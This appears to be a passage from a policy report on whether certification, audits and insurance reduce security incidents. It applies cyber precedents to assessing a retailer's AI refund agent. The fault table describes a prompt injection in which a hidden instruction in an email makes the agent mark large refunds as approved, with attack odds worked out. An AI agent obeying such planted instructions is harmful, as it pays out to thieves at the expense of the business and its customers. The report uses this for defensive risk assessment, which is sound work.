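*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses an instrumental variable to separate the effect of precautions from other differences between firms. An instrumental variable makes firms more likely to adopt a precaution but affects their incidents in no other way. Researchers compare firms with and without this influence, then divide the difference in incidents by the difference in precautions to estimate the precautions' effect.

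In this case, the push to adopt controls came from 2017 government security guidance. Of the 993 firms that knew about it, 384 said they had implemented it fully. These firms were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have a full set of six basic controls, including two-factor login and up-to-date software. After adjustment for size, industry and internet use, they were about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident. Dividing 5.8 by 15.4 gives a reduction of about 38 points in the chance of an incident from adopting all six controls. For the firms at greatest risk, the estimated chance of an incident in a year fell from 80% to 42%.

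The estimate is large but uncertain. Its standard error is 22 points, so the plausible range runs from a cut of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The instrument is also questionable. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance, but vigilant firms may avoid incidents in ways the survey didn't ask about, such as training staff to spot fraudulent email. They acknowledge that some firms may have followed the guidance because of an attack, but expect this to make the controls look less effective than they are.

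The study has two limits for an AI buyer. The firms reported their own controls, so it is evidence that precautions work but not that audits do. It also counted failed attacks as incidents, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm.

### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, controls on who has access, defences against malware, and prompt software updates. Organisations must renew the certificate every year. *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) reports that for the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, a certification body verifies the protections itself. In the year to June 2025, certifiers issued 38,591 ordinary certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates, according to the UK government.

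The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* cites insurance data showing that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim, and presents this as proof that the scheme works. The data don't prove that, because certified organisations may have been smaller or more careful to begin with. In an invented example where certificates have no effect, careful firms have a 1% yearly chance of a claim and careless firms have a 10% chance. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of the others are, 1.9% of certified firms claim each year, compared with 9.1% of the others, so the certificate would seem to cut claims by 79% through selection alone.

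The 92% figure still helps an insurer, which can use the certificate to pick safer customers without knowing why they are safer. But the figure doesn't show how much an uncertified firm would reduce its own risk by getting certified.

*Cyber Essentials FAQs*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a wealth management firm that required certification across its network of partner firms and then saw about 80% fewer incidents. This before-and-after figure has no similar network for comparison. If the firm acted after an unusually bad year, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

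### Equifax had a certificate

Equifax, an American company that collects people's credit histories, held a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, when attackers stole the personal data of more than 147.9 million people in 2017. *The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance* (Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev) reports that employees had left a known weakness unrepaired, although the standard requires companies to watch for new weaknesses and respond to them. Such certificates run for three years, so a buyer who checked only that Equifax's was valid could not have known whether the company had made recent repairs.

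The certificate may also have done harm, because Equifax's subsidiaries relied on it instead of carrying out proper security reviews of their own. Sceptics expect AI audits to create the same false comfort.

Danylak and colleagues also asked 437 people to imagine working for a certified cloud company where a colleague breaks the rules by sharing a password. A stronger warning about security breaches made participants more afraid, and those who were more afraid were more willing to follow the rules. A stronger warning about losing customers made participants less willing. The job was imaginary, but the answers suggest that a vendor may get little protection from certification if its staff see it as a sales requirement.

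### Cyber insurance priced the risk

Insurers have a financial reason to make companies safer, because they pay when things go wrong. Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI cover. CSIS argues that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and that it did so without the verification that would have let underwriters get clients to reduce risk as well as price it.

An insurer can stay profitable without making anyone safer, because it can charge every customer more the year after claims rise. To reduce the risk, it has to reward customers who take useful precautions, so it needs to know which precautions work and who has taken them. Cyber insurers knew little about either. Gandal and colleagues found almost no earlier statistical evidence that a firm's spending on security prevents attacks. Underwriters relied heavily on questionnaires to learn which precautions firms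 had taken. If an insurer takes $10,000 off the premium for two-factor login, a firm that uses it on half of its accounts can tick the same box as a firm that uses it on all of them.

CSIS also credits cyber underwriters with shaping companies' security practices, since the underwriters' questionnaires, and later some outside assessments, became the usual checklist. The two claims are compatible because a questionnaire can spread a good habit even if the insurer can't tell which customers have it.

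In 1959 American motor insurers founded a research institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. Crash tests are a better tool than questionnaires because they measure the car itself instead of relying on the manufacturer's answers. AI insurers are closer to using questionnaires than tests, and CSIS thinks they have not reached even that stage, because there is no AI equivalent of the standard cyber questionnaire. Underwriters at Beazley have begun to ask structured questions about how customers govern AI. Specialists such as Armilla and Munich Re test a system before they cover it, which is closer to a crash test, but they insure only a small part of the market.

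### Which of the useful features AI assessment has

Four features recur in the cases where harm or false reporting fell: surprise, penalties, rechecks and an outcome that outsiders could measure.

| Feature | Evidence from older industries | AI assessment at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Fewer deaths during unannounced hospital visits; random selection in California | Rare, because assessors usually agree dates and versions with the company |
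| Penalties | California's inspectors could enforce safety law | Available to the European Commission since August; from 2028 for audits in Illinois; little used in New York City |
| Rechecks | Unannounced repeat readings in the Gujarat pollution experiment | Occasional, such as the state comptroller's review of New York City's hiring audits |
| Measurable outcomes | Injury claims and hospital deaths | Good for attacks in a laboratory, poor for harm in use |

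No study separated the effects of the four, and none of them looks necessary. The safety certificates in the United States and Canada were associated with fewer injuries even though companies sought them voluntarily. Surprise visits alone helped, but the benefit ended with the visit. Gujarat combined all four, since the regulator could punish plants for the pollution that auditors reported.

AI is closest to having penalties, at least for frontier developers. Meta's housing settlement combined penalties with measurable outcomes. Surprise tests are harder to arrange because testers need a company's permission to attack its system, but a contract can give that permission in advance without setting a date. METR's staff at Anthropic may also see more than a visitor would.

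The biggest gap between AI and older industries is in measurable outcomes. Insurers, courts and hospitals count injuries and deaths independently of inspections, but nobody does the same for AI failures such as wrong refunds or leaked customer records.

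## Acting on the findings and checking whether incidents fall

Suppose the laboratory finds four faults in the retailer's refund agent. The retailer can rank them by average yearly loss.

| Fault | Yearly chance | Cost | Average yearly loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the agent mark large refunds as already approved | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 | Require a repair and a retest |
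| A stranger who quotes an order number gets the customer's address | 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 | Require a repair and a retest |
| A customer can split a $600 refund into three parts that nobody checks | 50% | $10,000 | $5,000 | Accept, with a daily cap per customer |
| The agent sometimes pays a customer with a similar name | Nearly 100% | $2,000 | $2,000 | Accept |

Each yearly chance depends on how often an attack works when somebody tries it, which the laboratory measures, and on how many people will try, which the retailer has to guess. If the hidden instruction works once in 50 attempts, a thief who sends 50 emails has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the retailer expects such a thief about once in 12 years, the yearly chance of a theft is about 5%. The retailer can halve and double its guess to see whether any decision changes.

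The ranking needs an exception for losses the retailer couldn't survive. A 1% chance of a $10 million loss also averages $100,000 a year, but it could bankrupt the company, so it belongs at the top of the list.

### Accept, limit, repair or decline

The retailer accepts the similar-name mistakes because preventing them would cost more than $2,000 a year. The daily cap addresses the split refunds.

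A daily limit on refunds can also reduce losses from the worst fault while the vendor works on a repair. If the payment system stops paying refunds at $5,000 a day and the retailer notices a theft within three days, a thief gets at most $15,000, and the average yearly loss falls from $100,000 to $750. The agent normally pays 60 refunds a day averaging $40, or $2,400 in total, so the limit would rarely affect honest customers. The retailer still needs the repair, because a thief could use up each day's limit and delay everyone else's refunds.

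*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the certifier and insurer AIUC, suggests how insurers should handle such repairs. It recommends two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between. Companies that fix their faults would keep their certificate and their insurance terms, while the others would face a higher premium or lose their cover.

In the retest, the laboratory should repeat the attack that worked and try new ones that exploit the same weakness. It should also check that honest customers still get their refunds. The retailer should decline the agent if the vendor won't allow a retest, if the weakness remains after a second repair, or if the agent needs so many limits that employees end up doing its work.

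### Terms for the vendor's contract

The retailer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it should settle four terms by then. The numbers are suggestions.

The first is a right to audit. The vendor agrees in advance that the retailer's laboratory may test the live agent with fake money twice a year and after any incident, on dates the retailer picks. A vendor with 20 customers can't reasonably host 40 tests a year, so it might offer one shared test instead, which is a fair substitute if the customers choose the laboratory and all receive the report.

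The vendor must also give notice of changes. Its draft contract offered five days, which is too short to arrange and run a test. The retailer should ask for 30 days and the right to stay on the old version until a retest. Urgent security repairs need an exception, with notice on the same day.

The retailer should ask for a clause requiring the vendor to report incidents within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), but a thief who finds an email that works on the agent can keep sending it all night. The clause has to define an incident, because the vendor's questionnaire and its logs were inconsistent about whether there had been any. It should also cover incidents at the vendor's other customers, with their names removed, since they use the same agent.

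Finally, the retailer's approval of the refund tool should expire after 12 months or when the vendor makes a material change, whichever comes first. Refunds then go to employees until the agent passes a new test. If the vendor won't cooperate, the retailer can end the contract without a penalty.

### Why findings expire

A test result describes one model with particular instructions, tools and data. If the vendor switches to a cheaper model, the new one may be vulnerable to attacks that the old one resisted. If the vendor adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, thieves gain a way to steal that the laboratory never tested. If the agent gains access to full purchase histories, it can leak more. A test result can also go out of date while the agent stays the same, because attackers invent new methods.

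Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each report to state the conditions it depends on, and each certificate to lapse or drop a level when those conditions no longer hold. An expiry date alone is not enough, because the agent may change before that date. If there is a 10% chance each month of a change that matters, a report has a 28% chance of still describing the live agent after a year (0.9¹²).

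But if every small edit cancelled the approval, the vendor might put off useful updates, including security repairs. Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against overreacting to changes, and acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new assessment. The retailer could match the test to the change:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New wording in the agent's instructions | Rerun 50 old attacks and 100 honest requests automatically |
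| New version of the same model | Rerun the automatic set and add 300 new attacks |
| Different model, new tool or new source of data | Stop automatic refunds until the agent passes a full test |
| No change for 12 months | Run a full test with current attack methods |

For insurers, Trout and colleagues recommend the rhythm that AIUC already uses, with quarterly tests and yearly audits.

### Monitoring between tests

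Between tests, the retailer has to watch the agent at work. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, insurers could ask to see error rates, signs that behaviour is drifting, how often people overrule the system, logs of its actions, and controls on updates. Monitoring the refund agent could start with three checks.

One is an alarm on the number of refunds. If the agent normally pays 60 a day, chance alone would push the number above 83 on about one day in 500, so a higher count is worth investigating. The retailer would have to raise the threshold after Christmas, when returns increase.

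A thief who takes only five refunds a day won't trigger that alarm, so an employee should also check 30 randomly chosen refunds each week. If 5% of refunds are wrong, the employee has a 79% chance of finding at least one wrong refund in the first week (1 − 0.95³⁰).

The retailer should also log near misses, which are failures that somebody catches before they do harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends such logs to measure how often a system fails, separately from how often a failure causes damage. If employees refused 3% of large refunds in May and 9% in June, something has probably changed, even if the retailer has lost no money.

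The model's developer could supply some of the missing information. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers tell insurers which model version a customer runs, whether its filters are on, and how often the agent takes high-impact actions. That would help the retailer catch a vendor that changed models without notice.

Monitoring usually detects a theft only after some money is gone, so it can't replace testing before launch. It also creates records that others may use against the retailer. According to the Mondaq article, insurers and customers are likely to argue over known problems that were visible in the data. A retailer that logs an alarm and ignores it could be worse off in such a dispute, so it should name the person who has to respond to alarms.

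### What counts as an incident, and out of how many

A single retailer can't learn from its own record whether assessments work. If its chance of an incident is 5% a year, it would have no incidents in 19 years out of 20 even without an assessment. Finding out requires comparing many companies that count the same kinds of incidents.

As of July 2025, there was no generally accepted definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The choice of definition greatly affects the count. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of failures and weaknesses in AI agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*, but only 184 involved real harm. Of the 487 records, 285 came from researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports, and only five of those involved harm. A laboratory that publishes a weakness in the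 refund agent could add to the registry even if no thief ever uses it, so counting every record as an incident would make an increase in testing look like an increase in danger.

The researcher also needs to know how much people use the systems. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. It estimates that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations on these topics rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimates rely on applying OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, and the paper's own model gives only a 59% probability that the number of harmful conversations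 rose while their share fell.

Trout and colleagues applied the same correction to frontier AI as a whole. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents rose to 3.8 times its starting level and their index of use rose to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Underreporting could account for the whole fall only if the share of incidents that become public had also dropped by about 80%. They suspect that underreporting has grown, and their index counts both real harms and account bans that may have prevented harm. A narrower comparison within OpenAI shows a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, its content-moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%.

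Recorded incidents can rise after an assessment even when actual incidents fall, because companies notice more of them. Suppose an assessment cuts retailers' true incident rate from 5% to 4%, but the better logs it recommends raise the share of incidents they notice from 50% to 80%. The recorded rate then rises from 2.5% to 3.2%. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a count that the assessment doesn't affect, as the California inspection study did.

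### Incident databases

Public databases are the easiest source of incident counts, but they rely heavily on news reports. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, had numbered its records up to 1618 by the end of July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new records from May to July, up from 109 in the previous three months, according to the earlier roundup. This 36% rise doesn't show that harm increased by the same amount. For example, the editors had searched systematically for older incidents in Kosovo, and Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of frequency.

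The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software gathers and sorts its entries from the news, and it listed about 17,991 of them around the end of September. Entries from a single day included a forecast that 11 million American workers would have to change occupations, a warning that Meta's shopping agent might hurt Apple's revenue, and Anthropic's prospectus. The monitor labels these as hazards, meaning they could lead to harm, but its total counts them together with actual incidents.

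Counts can differ even when they come from the same records. The MIT tracker, which reclassifies the AI Incident Database's entries, lists 179 incidents for 2023, 307 for 2024 and 453 for 2025, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Globaia reports that Stanford's AI Index gives 362 for 2025. Stanford's figure may be lower because editors added older events to the database after Stanford had counted.

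Few of these incidents resemble a failure of the refund agent. People caused 51% of them on purpose, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, and the most common type of system involved makes deepfake videos. An audit of a retailer's customer service wouldn't prevent someone from faking a celebrity's endorsement. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that databases built on news reports overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Journalists are also unlikely to report that a shop refunded the wrong customer.

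The companies have better records but good reason to keep them private. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a plaintiff's lawyer would want a detailed account of what went wrong. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would contribute, but acknowledges that they mostly haven't.

Legal reporting duties do little to fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, reporting was mandatory only in the EU and California, with New York to follow in 2027. The American laws cover only a handful of developers and the most severe events, and the EU's rules don't require authorities to publish or combine the reports. CSIS has proposed a federal incident database modelled on the aviation system in which pilots report their own mistakes. H.R. 9333, a bill in Congress, would define the main terms and create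 a path to federal reporting. McGregor suggests starting with security incidents, because governments already collect those reports and companies resist them less.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims have two advantages over news reports. An insurer checks each loss before paying, and it knows how many customers it covers, so it can calculate how often losses occur. But few AI losses have reached insurers so far, or at least few labelled as such. According to IT-Online, the insurer Allianz Commercial said in a November report that it was tracking AI claims worth millions of euros, including accidents allegedly caused by faulty vehicle safety systems. AI would still not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers, and insurers record some AI losses as cyber, crime or product liability claims.

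The number of insurance claims also depends on policy wording. A cyber policy may not pay when an agent misuses access that its owner gave it, a gap that Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* also describes. If insurers exclude AI from half of their policies, claims could halve without any system becoming safer. Certified companies could also file more claims than others simply because their certificate let them buy cover.

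RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates recorded incidents, while lawsuits mainly concern intellectual property. A researcher who used lawsuits to judge whether an assessment of the refund agent had reduced incidents would mostly be counting copyright disputes.

### Comparing companies with and without an assessment

Suppose researchers solved these problems and had a reliable count for every company. They would still need a fair comparison.

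The simplest way to check whether an assessment reduces incidents is to compare the number before and after it, but this misleads when companies buy an assessment after a bad year. If 100 retailers each have an incident and then buy an assessment that has no effect, about five will have an incident the next year, assuming a 5% annual rate. The assessment will seem to have cut incidents by 95%.

Comparing buyers with non-buyers in the same year avoids that mistake but leaves the selection effect. Researchers can calculate how strong that effect would have to be to explain a result. If unassessed companies have R times as many incidents as assessed ones, an unmeasured trait such as carefulness would have to be linked to both assessment and incidents by a factor of at least R + √(R(R − 1)). If assessed companies have half as many incidents, R is 2 and the factor is 3.4, so it would take a strong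 hidden difference to explain the result. If they have one-fifth fewer, R is 1.25 and the factor is 1.8, so a modest difference in carefulness could produce the result even if the assessments did nothing.

Researchers can make a better comparison when adoption is staggered. Suppose that in January an insurer starts to require an assessment at each customer's next renewal. By June, about half of the customers have had one, and the rest are waiting only because their policies renew later in the year. The renewal date has little to do with how careful a company is, so the two groups should be similar, and a model update or a wave of fraud would affect both. The comparison ends in December, when everyone has had an assessment. It would also be misleading if risky customers left for a less demanding insurer and the researchers dropped them from the count.

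Random assignment is the clearest way to test whether assessments reduce incidents. An insurer or a state agency could offer free assessments by lottery, which is also a fair way to allocate scarce assessors. Researchers should compare incidents among all the winners, including those who declined the offer, with incidents among all the losers, because those who accept may already be more careful.

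AI complicates a lottery study because one vendor serves many companies. If the laboratory finds a fault for a retailer that won the lottery, the vendor may repair the agent for all its customers, including those that lost. Both groups would then become safer, and the study would find no difference between them. Researchers would therefore have to hold the lottery among vendors.

### How many companies a study needs

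Incidents are rare, so even a perfect lottery needs many companies. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). If p₁ is the yearly incident rate without an assessment and p₂ the rate with one, the number of companies needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

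The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% power. For a cut of one-fifth, from 5% to 4%:

1. p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and p₂(1 − p₂) is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. Their sum is 0.0859.
2. The difference between the rates is 0.01, and its square is 0.0001. Dividing 0.0859 by 0.0001 gives 859.
3. Multiplying by 2.8², or about 7.85, gives about 6,700 companies in each group.

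With 6,700 companies in each group, the researchers would expect about 335 incidents without assessments and 268 with them. The difference is 67, and chance alone typically shifts that difference by about 24 in either direction. In a much smaller study, chance could easily hide the effect.

| Cut in a 5% yearly rate | Companies in each group | Cost of assessing one group at $60,000 each |
|---|---|---|
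| 10% | 28,400 | $1.7 billion |
| 20% | 6,700 | $400 million |
| 50% | 900 | $54 million |
| 60% | 590 | $35 million |

The retailer needed the 60% cut to break even in one year. A study of about 1,200 companies could therefore test whether assessments pay for themselves for a buyer like the retailer, but it would probably miss a smaller benefit that still mattered to the public.

Holding the lottery among vendors increases the number of retailers needed, because retailers that share an agent tend to have incidents together. If each vendor serves 20 retailers and their incidents have a correlation of 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Detecting a one-fifth cut in incidents would then take about 13,100 retailers in each group, spread over about 660 vendors.

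Researchers can study fewer companies if they choose ones at higher risk, as California's safety inspectors did when they drew their sample from dangerous industries. If 20% of companies have an incident each year, about 1,400 in each group are enough to detect a one-fifth cut in that rate. Researchers could also count something more common, such as wrong refunds in bank records, which might take only a few hundred companies. But an assessment that halves routine errors may do nothing to prevent a rare $2 million theft, so a small study of wrong refunds can't show whether the retailer is safer from its largest loss.
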